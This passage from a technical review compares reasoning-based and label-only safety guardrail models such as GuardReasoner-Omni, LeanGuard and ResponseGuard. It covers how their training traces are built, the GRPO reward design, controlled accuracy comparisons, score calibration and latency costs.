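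Even with the right label, a teacher may describe something that isn't in the item. *VCORE* (2025) notes that distilled reasoning often contains such invented or misplaced details, and that ordinary training gives them the same weight as everything else. Zhang and colleagues manually checked 200 of the analyses GPT-4 wrote for ShieldLM and judged 94.5% reasonable and 98% consistent with the label GPT-4 was given, though that label could itself be wrong.

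Teachers may also refuse to discuss harmful material. If a developer stores "I can't help with that" as a critique, the guard learns to write refusals instead of explanations. Deleting those items prevents this, but it also removes the content the teacher refused to discuss, which is often what the guard most needs to recognise. Zhu and colleagues don't explain how they handled refusals.

### What filtering can fix

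Zhu and colleagues call their critiques carefully curated but describe no filter, and *ThinkGuard* mentions filtering in its overview without explaining it. Simple filters include a program that searches for common refusal phrases and another model that checks whether each critique supports its label.

Finding wrong labels is harder, because a good critique written for a wrong label passes both checks. A developer can have a model judge each item without seeing the label, then have a person review the disagreements. Deleting the disagreements takes less work, but it also removes difficult items that people labelled correctly. That would be especially harmful for combined risks, where general models often make mistakes.

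A teacher model can also write several explanations for each item. *Towards Efficient CoT Distillation* (2025) presents a method for selecting a subset of these explanations, aiming to train a better model than the full set would.

Earlier experiments suggest that filtering out poorly argued critiques would improve verdicts only a little. ShieldLM kept more than half the benefit of its analyses on every test set when the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote them, and the small models that Wadhwa and colleagues trained did nearly as well with shuffled explanations. Correcting labels would probably improve verdicts more for the same effort.

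The quality of the critiques matters more if people will read the guard's explanations. In a small study by Helff and colleagues, three people each reviewed LlavaGuard's output for 105 images and agreed with 88% of the ratings but only 81% of the explanations. Annotators had checked the ratings in LlavaGuard's training data, but the explanations came straight from a model.

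## Training a guardrail to reason before its verdict

A reasoning guard explains its reasoning before giving a verdict. For ShieldLM and ThinkGuard, this order worked worse than giving the verdict first when the models were trained with supervised fine-tuning alone. GuardReasoner-Omni adds reinforcement learning. The guard generates its own reasoning, and training reinforces the outputs that end in correct verdicts.

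### What the trace changes

A label-only guard calculates p(y | x), the probability of verdict y given item x. A reasoning guard first writes a trace r, then calculates p(y | x, r). Each word it writes is fed back into the network, so the verdict can draw on the whole trace. For the rooftop message, the trace can mention both the edge of the roof and the second meaning of "fly" before the guard gives its verdict.

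A trace that misses the edge will push the verdict the other way. Suppose the guard mentions the edge in 70% of its traces and then gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.95, while in the other 30% it gives "unsafe" only 0.20. Across all traces,

p(unsafe | x) = 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.725

In any single run, though, the score at the verdict is either 0.95 or 0.20, so it no longer reflects how unsure the guard was about the item before it started writing. This may be why moving the threshold had almost no effect on Yang and colleagues' video guard. An operator could average the scores from several traces, but generating each one takes compute.

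*RSafe* (2025) also uses reinforcement learning to train a guard to reason, and predicts that the reasoning will help most with attacks and with kinds of harm missing from the training data.

### Traces from a teacher and a judge

The current GuardReasoner-Omni has three or seven billion parameters and starts from Qwen2.5-Omni, like OmniGuard. Its training set has 181,000 items covering text, images, video and audio. *GuardReasoner-Omni* describes three rounds of work on each trace:

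1. A teacher model receives the item with the correct labels for the request and the answer, and writes short reasoning steps that lead to each label. Its instructions are to cover as many harmful elements as it can find and not to mention that it had the labels.
2. A judge model checks whether the steps are consistent and sufficient to support the label, and whether they are complete and faithful to the item. It lists any faulty steps and how to fix them.
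3. The teacher revises only the steps on that list.

Software checks the format and labels of each teacher output. If an item fails, the process starts again, and the researchers discard the item after three failed attempts. The researchers also instruct both models to treat the material as data and not to refuse, but an item the teacher keeps refusing would still be discarded.

The judge can catch a harmful detail that the teacher overlooked or invented. It is less likely to catch a wrong label, because it receives the label too. The judge also doesn't check the teacher's revisions.

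Supervised fine-tuning on these traces trains the guard to write reasoning steps about the request, then about the answer, before giving the two verdicts. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to cheat in an exam, and the assistant lists several methods before recommending study. The guard's reasoning mentions this advice, but it still labels the answer harmful because it includes cheating methods.

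### Scoring the guard's own outputs

During fine-tuning, the guard sees only good reasoning traces, but in use it has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes. Reinforcement learning gives it practice at this. The guard writes eight outputs for each item, and a program assigns each a reward.

An output earns half a point for the right verdict on the request and half for the right verdict on the answer. If the format is wrong, it earns zero. If both verdicts are right but the output has more than a target number of tokens, it loses part of the point:

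reward = 1 − β × tanh((L − T) / T)

where L is the output's length, T is the target and β is the weight of the penalty. The tanh function rises from 0 towards 1, so the penalty never reaches β.

Suppose β is 0.3 and T is 300. A fully correct output of 450 tokens has a penalty of 0.3 × tanh(0.5), or about 0.14, so its reward is about 0.86. An output with only one correct verdict gets 0.5 at any length. A fully correct output always gets more than 0.7, so the guard can't increase its reward by giving up a correct verdict for a shorter output. The paper uses stricter settings, with a β of 0.4 and a T of 250, which would give the 450-token output a reward of about 0.73.

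This reward counts a missed harm and a false alarm as equally bad, which may not suit every operator. *MedGuardBench* (2026) trains guards to judge whether medication is safe for a particular patient, and it penalizes missed unsafe cases most heavily. Guards trained with this penalty caught the highest share of unsafe cases, but another training method had the best overall accuracy.

The reward also does not depend on the content of the reasoning trace, so a guard that reaches the right verdict through bad reasoning gets the same reward as one that reaches it through good reasoning.

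### Group relative policy optimisation

Reinforcement learning makes an output more likely if it did better than expected and less likely if it did worse. The older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), gets its expectation from a second network, often about as large as the model being trained. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which replaces that network with the average reward of several outputs for the same item. Each output's advantage is

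advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are. GuardReasoner-Omni uses groups of eight, but four are enough to show the calculation. With the settings from the example, the four rewards below have an average of 0.59 and a standard deviation of 0.386.

| Output | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
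| Both verdicts right, 300 tokens | 1.00 | +1.06 |
| Both verdicts right, 450 tokens | 0.86 | +0.70 |
| One verdict right | 0.50 | −0.23 |
| Both verdicts wrong | 0.00 | −1.53 |

Training raises the probability of every token in the first two outputs and lowers it in the last two. The method doesn't identify which sentence led to the mistake, so it also makes any sound steps in the bad outputs less likely. Over many groups of outputs, steps that usually lead to correct verdicts should become more likely.

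An output's advantage depends on the other outputs in its group. The output with one correct verdict counts as a failure here, but if the other three had got both verdicts wrong, its advantage would have been +1.73.

GRPO also limits how much a single update can change the model. It divides an output's probability under the new weights by its probability under the weights that produced it. With a limit of 0.2, once this ratio passes 1.2 for a good output, raising its probability further no longer improves the training objective. The original method also penalizes drifting from the starting model, but GuardReasoner-Omni drops this penalty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that the penalty matters when a learned model gives the rewards, because that model becomes unreliable on unfamiliar outputs, a problem that a program checking labels doesn't have.

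### Keeping the items that split the guard

If all eight outputs earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that when outputs are simply right or wrong, the strength of the update is proportional to

√(k × (G − k)) / G

where k of the G outputs are right. For a group of eight, this is 0.50 with four right, 0.33 with one or seven right, and zero with none or all right.

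GuardReasoner-Omni therefore filters the training items before this stage. It runs the fine-tuned guard eight times on each item and keeps the item only if some predictions are right and some are wrong. An item that the guard gets right half the time has a 99% chance of being kept. The chance falls to 57% for an item it gets right 90% of the time, and to 8% for one it gets right 99% of the time.

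Dropping items that the guard always gets wrong may remove examples of the combined risks it most needs to learn. But the rule probably also removes some labelling errors, because the guard will seem wrong every time if an item's label is wrong.

The selection becomes outdated as the guard learns to get the chosen items right every time. *DAPO* (2025) deals with this by sampling extra items throughout training and discarding those whose outputs are all right or all wrong. However, *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) finds that on items a model usually gets wrong, this filtering strengthens the push away from wrong outputs more than the pull towards right ones. This drawback should matter less for a guard's verdict, where avoiding "safe" means choosing "unsafe", than for its reasoning, which can go wrong in many ways.

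### What reinforcement learning added

The paper compares the guard after fine-tuning with two versions that also went through GRPO, one of them without the length penalty.

| Training | Size | Prompt F1 | Response F1 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 3 billion | 85.3% | 71.5% | 278 |
| GRPO, no length penalty | 3 billion | 86.2% | 71.4% | 281 |
| Full GRPO | 3 billion | 86.2% | 72.8% | 177 |
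| Fine-tuning only | 7 billion | 85.4% | 71.8% | 280 |
| GRPO, no length penalty | 7 billion | 86.1% | 73.1% | 280 |
| Full GRPO | 7 billion | 86.4% | 72.9% | 177 |

Full GRPO raised F1 by about one point and shortened the outputs by over a third. The shorter outputs matter more in practice because they save time and computing, since the guard has to finish its trace before giving a verdict.

A penalty of at most 0.4 can have such a large effect because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all four outputs in a group are correct, and two lose 0.14 for length. The rewards are 1.00, 1.00, 0.86 and 0.86, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Two correct and two completely wrong outputs would get the same advantages. Once the guard gets an item right every time, training on that item adjusts only for length, as strongly as it would for correctness.

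*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes leaving out the division. The advantages would then be ±0.07 for the difference in length and ±0.5 for the difference in verdicts. The paper also warns that GRPO can make wrong answers longer, because the original formula averages over an output's tokens, so each token in a long wrong answer is penalized less. GuardReasoner-Omni's traces barely changed in length without the length penalty, so the model does not seem to have had this problem.

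### How the design changed over four versions

GuardReasoner-Omni is the latest in a series of guardrail models by overlapping teams. Its first version, from February 2026, did not handle audio and came in different model sizes from the later one, so results reported for "GuardReasoner-Omni" can come from either version.

| | GuardReasoner | GuardReasoner-VL | GuardReasoner-Omni, first version | GuardReasoner-Omni, current version |
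|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Text | Text, images | Text, images, video | Text, images, video, audio |
| Training items | 127,000 | 123,000 | 148,000 | 181,000 |
| Parameters, billions | 1, 3, 8 | 3, 7 | 2, 4 | 3, 7 |
| Items kept for the second stage | Some outputs wrong | All outputs wrong | Some outputs wrong | Some outputs wrong |
| Second stage | DPO | GRPO | GRPO | GRPO |
| Effect of length on the reward | None | Longer is better if wrong | Longer is better if wrong | Shorter is better if right |

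In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 460,000 reasoning steps from known labels. Their second stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a correct output more likely relative to an incorrect one for the same item. They gave more weight to items with more incorrect outputs. To find more such items, they also sampled outputs from three other guards, each trained on part of the data.

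DPO in this form learns from outputs collected before this training stage begins, while GRPO samples new ones from the guard as it trains. *DeepSeekMath* compared fixed and fresh samples on mathematics, using a simpler training method, and found that fresh samples did clearly better later in training. By then, the model had changed from the version that generated the fixed samples.

Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) moved to GRPO and added images in *GuardReasoner-VL*. GPT-4o, again given the labels, wrote 631,000 reasoning steps for 123,000 items. The researchers kept only items that the fine-tuned guard got wrong in all four tries. These items can still produce the mixed groups that GRPO needs, because four tries can miss an occasional success. A guard that is right 10% of the time will fail all four tries 66% of the time, but a group of 16, the size used in training, will include at least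 one correct output 81% of the time.

Their reward also gives groups with no correct outputs something to learn from:

reward = (s − 1) / min(ℓ, β)²

Here s is the share of verdicts that are right (0, 0.5 or 1), ℓ is the trace's length as a fraction of the maximum, and β is a cap. A fully correct output gets 0 at any length. With β = 1, an output with both verdicts wrong gets −4 at half the maximum length and −1 at the full length. This was meant to make the guard think longer about items it gets wrong. However, an output with one wrong verdict gets −2 at half length, so it scores worse than a full-length output with two wrong verdicts.

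A second version, GuardReasoner-VL-Eco, sets the cap at one sixth and gives no reward for extra length beyond it. For the seven-billion-parameter guard, this cut the average output from 208 tokens to 180 and lowered F1 from 78.3% to 77.2%.

Liu and colleagues also made harder items by joining the texts and merging the images of two existing ones. They labelled the new item harmful if either original was harmful. These items made up a fifth of the 12,000 in the GRPO stage. They give the guard practice at finding harm hidden among harmless material, but not at recognising harm that arises only when harmless parts are combined. If "I want to fly" came from one harmless item and the rooftop photo from another, the rule would label the result harmless.

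The first version of *GuardReasoner-Omni* kept the reward for length after a mistake but limited it. An output with any wrong verdict got a bonus of 0.2 × tanh(L / 300), where L is its length in tokens, so a 450-token output with a single correct verdict earned 0.68 in total. The bonus was too small to make up for a wrong verdict, but it still rewarded the guard for writing more whenever it was wrong. The current version removes the bonus and penalises length in correct outputs instead.

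None of these rewards measures whether the reasoning helped. In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) measure this directly in a text guard for the bank Capital One. When the guard chooses to reason, they also sample a verdict from it without reasoning and compare the two verdicts.

| Verdict without reasoning | Verdict with reasoning | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.5 |
| Right | Right, on a hard case | +1.0 |
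| Right | Right, on an easy case | +0.8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.75 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.25 |

The guard is therefore penalized most when its reasoning leads it to a wrong verdict that it would otherwise have got right. The extra samples mean training takes more compute, and a single pair of samples can be misleading because the verdict might have changed by chance.

### What the headline comparisons leave open

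The seven-billion-parameter GuardReasoner-Omni has an average F1 of 86.4% on prompts and 72.9% on responses across all modalities. The table breaks down the results for text, images (including image-and-text pairs) and audio. The averages give larger test sets more weight, and some are calculated from the paper's scores on individual sets. Qwen3-Omni had no guard training.

| Average F1 | GuardReasoner-Omni | GuardReasoner-VL | Qwen3-Omni |
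|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, text | 82.0% | 80.0% | 76.9% |
| Prompts, images | 92.4% | 76.1% | 47.4% |
| Prompts, audio | 86.0% | n/a | 83.6% |
| Responses, text | 75.0% | 75.8% | 68.8% |
| Responses, images | 70.6% | 63.4% | 63.3% |
| Responses, audio | 87.8% | n/a | 85.6% |

GuardReasoner-Omni leads most clearly on prompts with images, but nearly all of its lead over GuardReasoner-VL on those prompts comes from two of the five test sets. The older GuardReasoner-VL is slightly ahead on text responses.

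Comparing GuardReasoner-Omni with GuardReasoner-VL can't show what reasoning adds, because both models reason. They differ in their base models, training data and rewards. GuardReasoner-VL also wasn't built for video. In the first version's tests, the researchers ran it on 16 frames from each clip and counted the clip as flagged if the model flagged any frame, which ignores the order of events. It averaged 76.9% on video prompts, compared with 94.8% for the four-billion-parameter GuardReasoner-Omni, which had trained on videos from several of the same collections.

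OmniGuard reasons before its verdict, while the researchers asked Qwen3-Omni for verdicts alone, but the two models also differ in other ways. OmniGuard was built on a different base model and, unlike Qwen3-Omni, was trained on 181,000 safety items. That training could account for much of the gap between them, since training on labels alone produced most of OmniGuard's improvement over its base model.

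GuardReasoner-VL's headline result has the same problem. It beat the runner-up by 19.27 points, but the runner-up was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it was built from, before any safety training. The scores are averages over test sets covering text and images, and the text-only guards scored zero on every set with images, so their averages were too low to compete. On text prompts alone, the eight-billion-parameter GuardReasoner scored 81.1%, ahead of GuardReasoner-VL at 79.9%.

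Isolating the effect of reasoning requires comparing two guards with the same base model and training items, one trained on reasoning traces and the other only on labels. Liu and colleagues trained a label-only version of GuardReasoner-VL and report that it did worse than the version fine-tuned on traces. GuardReasoner-Omni's comparison of training stages doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the guard reasons at every stage.

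## Whether reasoning makes verdicts more accurate

A fair test of reasoning keeps the base model, training items and training schedule the same, and changes only whether the guard learns to write out its reasoning before its verdict. Researchers should also repeat the training, because the gains from reasoning are often about one point of F1, and two runs of the same recipe can differ by half a point.

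A guard model trained on reasoning traces can also give its verdict without writing a trace first. Testing it both ways shows whether the benefit comes from training on traces or from writing one before each verdict. If the benefit comes from training, an operator can get it without generating the extra text.

### Guards trained with and without traces

Two papers, both on text, come close to this standard. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) of NVIDIA fine-tuned two base models on WildGuardMix, with and without reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-R1. Na fine-tuned two smaller models on the 127,465 items used for the original GuardReasoner and averaged the results of three training runs. The table shows average F1. Scores are comparable only within a row because the papers use different test sets.

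| Base model | Tests | Labels only | With reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Safety benchmarks | 83.2% | 84.1% | +0.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Custom policies | 84.5% | 87.8% | +3.3 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | Safety benchmarks | 80.7% | 83.0% | +2.3 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | Custom policies | 83.1% | 83.4% | +0.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 1.24 billion | Safety benchmarks | 81.42% | 81.35% | −0.07 |
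| T5, 220 million | Safety benchmarks | 80.02% | 72.97% | −7.05 |

The largest model's gain of 0.9 points comes entirely from two of the nine test sets. Reasoning raised F1 from 72.4% to 79.3% on OpenAI Moderation and from 87.9% to 93.8% on XSTest responses. On the other seven sets, the reasoning guard scored 0.7 points lower on average. Sreedhar and colleagues describe the two sets with gains as harder. Their difficulty may explain the gains, but OpenAI also labelled its set under its own policy, so the reasoning traces may have helped the guard apply rules that differ from those used to label its training data.

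The larger gain on custom policies is also uneven. Reasoning barely changed the score (87.1% to 87.6%) on one of the two test collections, which covers rules such as a ban on tax advice. It raised F1 from 81.8% to 88.2% on the other, CoSA, which describes settings where the usual rules don't apply, such as a game that permits slurs or a legal office that needs graphic descriptions. With Gemma, F1 rose by only two points on CoSA and fell slightly on the other collection. The evidence that reasoning helps a guard follow unfamiliar policies therefore comes mostly from one model and one set of scenarios, although SingGuard's slow mode was also about two points more accurate than its fast mode on changing rules.

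Sreedhar and colleagues found that a reasoning guard needs little training data. Its average F1 was 74.6% with 500 training items, 78.0% with 1,000, 82.8% with 2,500 and 84.0% with 5,000, and training on the full set added almost nothing. They conclude that reasoning guards need less data than label-only guards, but they report no results for label-only guards trained on the smaller samples. *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025) makes that comparison with 1,000 items and a three-billion-parameter model, and the reasoning guard did better in every language tested. However, the reasoning guard was trained with reinforcement learning and the label-only guard with supervised fine-tuning, so the training method may explain some of the difference.

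### LeanGuard and the case against

In Na's test on Llama 3.2, reasoning made no measurable difference. The scores with and without it are 0.07 points apart, while repeated runs varied by up to 0.4. The drop on T5 is much larger, but Na gives it less weight because T5 seems to have been particularly prone to errors when it had to continue its own text.

The Llama result is also limited because each guard went through the data only once, and training adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Writing a useful trace is harder to learn than choosing between two words, so a single pass may favour the label-only guard. The published GuardReasoner-1B has the same base model but had longer training and a preference stage. It reaches 82.05%, only 0.63 points above Na's label-only version, which did not get the longer training.

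Na then dropped the chat-style language model and built LeanGuard on ModernBERT, an encoder with 395 million parameters. An encoder reads text in both directions, so the vector for each word can reflect the words before and after it. LeanGuard writes no text, and three small output layers give the verdicts on the request, the answer and whether the answer is a refusal. It averaged 82.90%, slightly ahead of both GuardReasoner-1B and GuardReasoner-3B (82.50%), with about a hundredth of the computation.

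This makes LeanGuard a strong practical choice for English text, but the comparison isn't a controlled test of reasoning because ModernBERT is newer and differs in design and pretraining. The only comparison at three billion parameters is between GuardReasoner-3B and the encoder, so Na's conclusion that reasoning doesn't help "at both 1.24B and 3B" also goes too far.

LeanGuard also tolerates bad labels well. With 30% of its training labels flipped, its F1 fell from 83.0% to 80.6%. Na did not train a reasoning guard on the same flipped labels, so the experiment can't show which design tolerates them better.

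### Traces that rarely change the verdict

Na had a reasoning guard generate new traces for the same items and took a majority vote, which changed the verdict on 5.08% of the items. Na takes this as a sign that the verdict is set before the guard starts generating the trace.

A guard's verdict can depend on its reasoning trace even if resampling the trace never changes the verdict. Suppose a guard would pass the rooftop message if it had to answer at once, but every trace it writes mentions the edge of the roof and ends in "unsafe". Resampling would not reveal that reasoning had changed the verdict. The better test is to compare verdicts with and without a trace. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning's Razor* with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Without reasoning, it wrongly flagged 1,095 safe items. Reasoning corrected 705 of these and introduced 63 new false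 alarms.

Na's second piece of evidence is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity at the verdict, which gave almost the same confidence, about 0.67, early in the trace and at the end. Chegini and colleagues cut traces off after each token, asked for a verdict, and found that confidence in wrong verdicts climbed steadily. Both findings could be correct because the two methods measure different things, but together they make it hard to say that the trace never matters.

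Sreedhar and colleagues trained one guard model to give verdicts with or without written reasoning, so that they could separate the effect of training on reasoning traces from the effect of writing them out. Half of the training items had traces and half had only labels, and a marker in the input selected the mode.

| Average F1 on safety benchmarks | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Gemma 3, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
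| Trained on labels only | 83.2% | 80.7% |
| Trained on both, answers at once | 84.7% | 81.6% |
| Trained on both, reasons first | 84.6% | 83.0% |

For Llama, the whole gain came from training on reasoning traces, and writing them at inference time added nothing. For Gemma, both helped. Because OmniGuard's critiques follow the verdict, the one to two points it gained from them must also have come from training alone. On custom policies, however, the Llama guard did better when it reasoned first, scoring 86.8% against 85.5% without reasoning.

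Long traces did not help much either. On the safety benchmarks, Llama guards scored 84.1% whether they were trained on one-sentence traces of about 15 tokens or on traces of about 300 tokens. On custom policies, the guards trained on short traces did worse, scoring 85.4% against 87.8%.

Reinforcement learning may help reasoning improve accuracy, but the results conflict. Sreedhar and colleagues tried the reinforcement learning method GRPO with many settings, and the best version lowered average F1 by 1.1%. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) found that, after supervised fine-tuning, giving the verdict first generally matched or beat explaining first. GRPO then raised the explain-first score on multilingual prompts from 74.19% to 79.34%, above the verdict-first score from fine-tuning alone.

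### ResponseGuard and images

The closest thing to a fair test for images is the comparison of GuardReasoner-VL with its label-only version. Liu and colleagues found that the reasoning version did better at both model sizes, but they tested only prompts.

Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, looked at responses with a different kind of comparison. ResponseGuard is a label-only guard with two billion parameters, trained on GuardReasoner-VL's 123,093 items after Na had removed the traces. It condenses the request, the answer and any image into one vector, then compares that vector with two learned reference vectors for safe content and four for harmful content. For each reference it calculates e^(cosine similarity / 0.2), and

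p(harmful) = H / (H + S)

where H is the average over the harmful references and S the average over the safe ones. Suppose the similarities are 0.2 and 0.1 for the safe references, and 0.5, 0.1, 0 and 0 for the harmful ones. S is then 2.18 and H is 3.96, so the probability is 0.64. Using several references lets the guard recognise quite different kinds of harm without needing a label for each.

| Average F1 | ResponseGuard, 2 billion | GuardReasoner-VL, 3 billion |
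|---|---|---|
| Responses, all | 77.31% | 76.56% |
| Responses, text | 79.71% | 78.83% |
| Responses, with images | 71.60% | 71.19% |
| Prompts, all | 75.91% | 78.71% |
| Prompts, text | 77.76% | 78.74% |
| Prompts, harmful-image set | 65.52% | 70.93% |
| Prompts, SPA-VL (images) | 82.41% | 86.47% |

The comparison shows that a label-only guard can score about as well as a reasoning guard on responses, but ResponseGuard's lead is too small to prove that it is the better guard. GuardReasoner-VL-Eco, the version with shorter traces, scores within 0.2 points of it. Na also trained a second label-only guard of the same size from another base model, and it averaged 76.69% on responses. Changing the base model thus moved the score by about as much as ResponseGuard's lead.

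On prompts, the reasoning guard leads by 2.8 points, mostly because of the two image sets. ResponseGuard's precision falls from 81.7% on text sets to 67.7% on image sets, while its recall falls much less, so it tends to flag too many images. Na suspects a perception problem and suggests that both guards are limited by their vision encoders, which stayed frozen (unchanged) during training.

A limit that both guards share can't by itself explain why one does better. The different base models, the extra billion parameters or the reasoning could explain the gap, but the experiment can't separate their effects. Na did not test an unfrozen encoder and presents the explanation as a hypothesis.

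GuardReasoner-VL seems to make limited use of images when it gives its verdict. At that point, about 6% of its attention goes to the image tokens, compared with 47% if its attention were spread evenly. But the model may already have copied the relevant information from the image into earlier parts of its reasoning trace. Resampling the trace changed 7.8% of verdicts on images and 2.5% on text, so the trace has at least somewhat more influence when there is an image.

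### Stopping an answer partway

ResponseGuard is fast enough to run again after every sentence of a streamed answer. With a threshold of 0.5, it stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished and withheld 87.7% of the harmful text. Half of the stops came within the first 7% of the answer. Na attributes these early stops to harmful answers being recognizable from their first sentence or two. But the guard also receives the request as input, so a harmful question may sometimes trigger the stop.

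It also interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers. If the same rates held in the half-percent stream from the start of the report, ResponseGuard would stop 475 of 500 harmful answers and interrupt about 28,400 of 99,500 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its interruptions would be correct. Harmless answers in a safety benchmark are probably harder to judge than everyday ones, but the false-alarm rate on everyday answers would have to be far lower before a general chatbot could use this setting. With the threshold raised to 0.56, ResponseGuard still stopped 94.3% of harmful answers, which suggests that an operator could raise it further, but Na gives no false-alarm rate for 0.56.

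### Why reasoning guards' scores bunch at 0 and 1

A reasoning guard's score depends heavily on the trace it has written. If the trace ends with "the user may be about to jump, so this request is harmful", nearly any language model would continue with "unsafe". Training strengthens this effect, because the teacher models had the correct label and every example trace leads to the verdict that follows it.

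For one safe ToxicChat prompt, Chegini and colleagues found that the model's probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% at the start of its reasoning to 99% at the end. In Na's tests, 99.8% of GuardReasoner-VL's scores were at 0 or 1.

This barely lowers F1 at the usual threshold, but it greatly lowers recall at a low false-positive rate. Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on GuardReasoner's training data. When the model reasoned, it caught 76.9% of harmful items on average and wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe ones. In a test with 1,000 of each, that means 769 correct flags and 153 false alarms. To get the false-positive rate down to 1%, an operator has to raise the threshold until only ten false alarms remain. If the scores of flagged items were in random order, the same share of correct flags would be lost, leaving about 50 and a recall of 5%.

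The actual figure was 13.8%, so the scores retained a little order. Without reasoning, the same model had a recall of 40.0% at the same rate. On XSTest, the reasoning mode caught 97.4% of harmful responses at the normal threshold but none at a 1% false-positive rate, because too many of its most confident verdicts were false alarms.

This is better evidence than the comparison between LeanGuard, with 44.8% recall, and a reasoning guard, with 10.1%, because those were two different models. General models with no guard training showed the same pattern. QwQ-32B had a recall of 30.6% without reasoning and 16.8% with it. When asked to state its confidence as a number, it did even worse, with an average recall of 10.0% or 15.5% and zero on several test sets.

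Reasoning improved accuracy in *Reasoning's Razor*, by up to 11.1% in the fine-tuned models. This result and Na's come from different comparisons, so they don't necessarily conflict. The safety model's training data included reasoning traces, so it probably hadn't been trained to give a verdict without reasoning first. Na's label-only guard had been trained to give its verdict immediately.

Recalibration can't restore the lost recall. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same number, which might turn a score of 0.999 into 0.9 but leaves the items in the same order. It reduced ResponseGuard's calibration error from 4.3% to 1.5%. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a study of scientific question answering, distinguishes models that are merely overconfident from those whose scores have collapsed to the extremes and lost the information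 recalibration needs. It found this collapse in some reasoning models, such as gpt-oss, and less of it in others, such as DeepSeek-R1. How developers train a model to reason may therefore matter more than whether it reasons.

Confidence scores can also be unreliable in guards that don't write a reasoning trace. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard was among the most accurate guards it tested but was often wrong with over 90% confidence.

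Chegini and colleagues tried two remedies. When QwQ-32B reasoned, telling it to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised its recall on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1%. Averaging the scores with and without reasoning often worked better. On the safety tests with Qwen2.5-32B, the average had the highest accuracy, at 82.2%. Its recall at the 1% rate was 33.0%, compared with 24.1% when the model reasoned and 36.1% when it didn't. But averaging requires a reasoning trace for every item, so it saves no time.

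### What a trace costs in time

Estimates of the resources a reasoning guard uses range from under three times to 150 times those of a label-only guard, mostly because researchers measure resource use differently. The middle row of the table comes from *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026).

| Measured by | Conditions | Label-only | Reasoning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
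| Na | One workstation processor | 0.068 s | 10.1 s | 150 |
| Sai and colleagues | One H100 processor | 0.111 s | 4.41 s | 40 |
| Sreedhar and colleagues | Many items at once, eight A100 processors | 0.019 s | 0.051 s | 2.7 |

Sreedhar and colleagues divide the total time by the number of items. Processors can generate many traces in parallel, so an operator can use this average to estimate how much hardware is needed, but not how long each user waits. Na's figure is closer to that wait, which matters most when a guard has to approve an answer before anyone reads it. Each image adds about 0.09 seconds, which would reduce the ratio from 150 to about 65.

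Some newer guards learn from reasoning traces but don't write them. Sai and colleagues start with a guard that reasons in words, then replace one written step at a time with a hidden step, in which the model's next input is a vector based on its last output. The resulting guard, CoLaGuard, takes six hidden steps and 0.34 seconds. Its average F1 is 83.78%, against 83.77% for the eight-billion-parameter GuardReasoner. With no hidden steps, F1 fell to 80.92%, but the guard had been trained with six. Sai and colleagues did not train a label-only guard on the same data, so part of CoLaGuard's result may come from the data alone.

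*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes a guard that does its hidden reasoning in one pass rather than in a sequence of steps. The guard adds 32 learned tokens to the input: eight for a harmless reading of the prompt, eight for a harmful one and 16 for weighing the two. It scored higher than its teacher, a reasoning model, in six of nine comparisons, averaged 0.2 points higher across all nine, and ran 19.4 times as fast on single items. It can write out a reasoning trace afterwards on request.

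### Reconciling the results

In controlled tests on ordinary text safety benchmarks, the effect of reasoning on F1 ranged from zero to about two points, excluding the small T5. These benchmarks may require little reasoning. Na found that a single weighted sum of the values in LeanGuard's internal vector ranks a harmful item above a harmless one about 93% of the time. If one weighted sum can nearly separate the two classes, a guard has few intermediate steps to work through.

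Reasoning should help more when the answer has to be worked out from several facts. *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) gives a clear example from outside moderation, in which a model should refuse impossible image edits. The researchers trained one version with a reason for each refusal and another with generic refusals. For mazes, where the model has to trace a path to know whether a request is possible, removing the reasons cut correct refusals from 96.0% to 41.3%. In the other six categories, correct refusals fell only from 92.4% to 86.6%. The version without reasons was trained only once, but the drop on mazes is too large for that to matter much.

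Applying a policy with exceptions is more like solving a maze than spotting an insult is, which fits the gains on CoSA. Combined risks may fall in between. A guard has to connect the rooftop with the word "fly", but that is one step, and the notes JudiAct writes before its verdicts added at most 1.5 points. Comparing guards built on the same base model, with and without reasoning, on pairs such as the rooftop and the airport would be more informative than another average over familiar benchmarks.

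The choice of metric accounts for most of the remaining disagreement. An operator who cares about F1 at the default threshold might accept a reasoning trace for a small gain in that score, but at a 1% false-positive rate, the same trace can reduce recall by more than half.

### A fast guard first, reasoning for the uncertain cases

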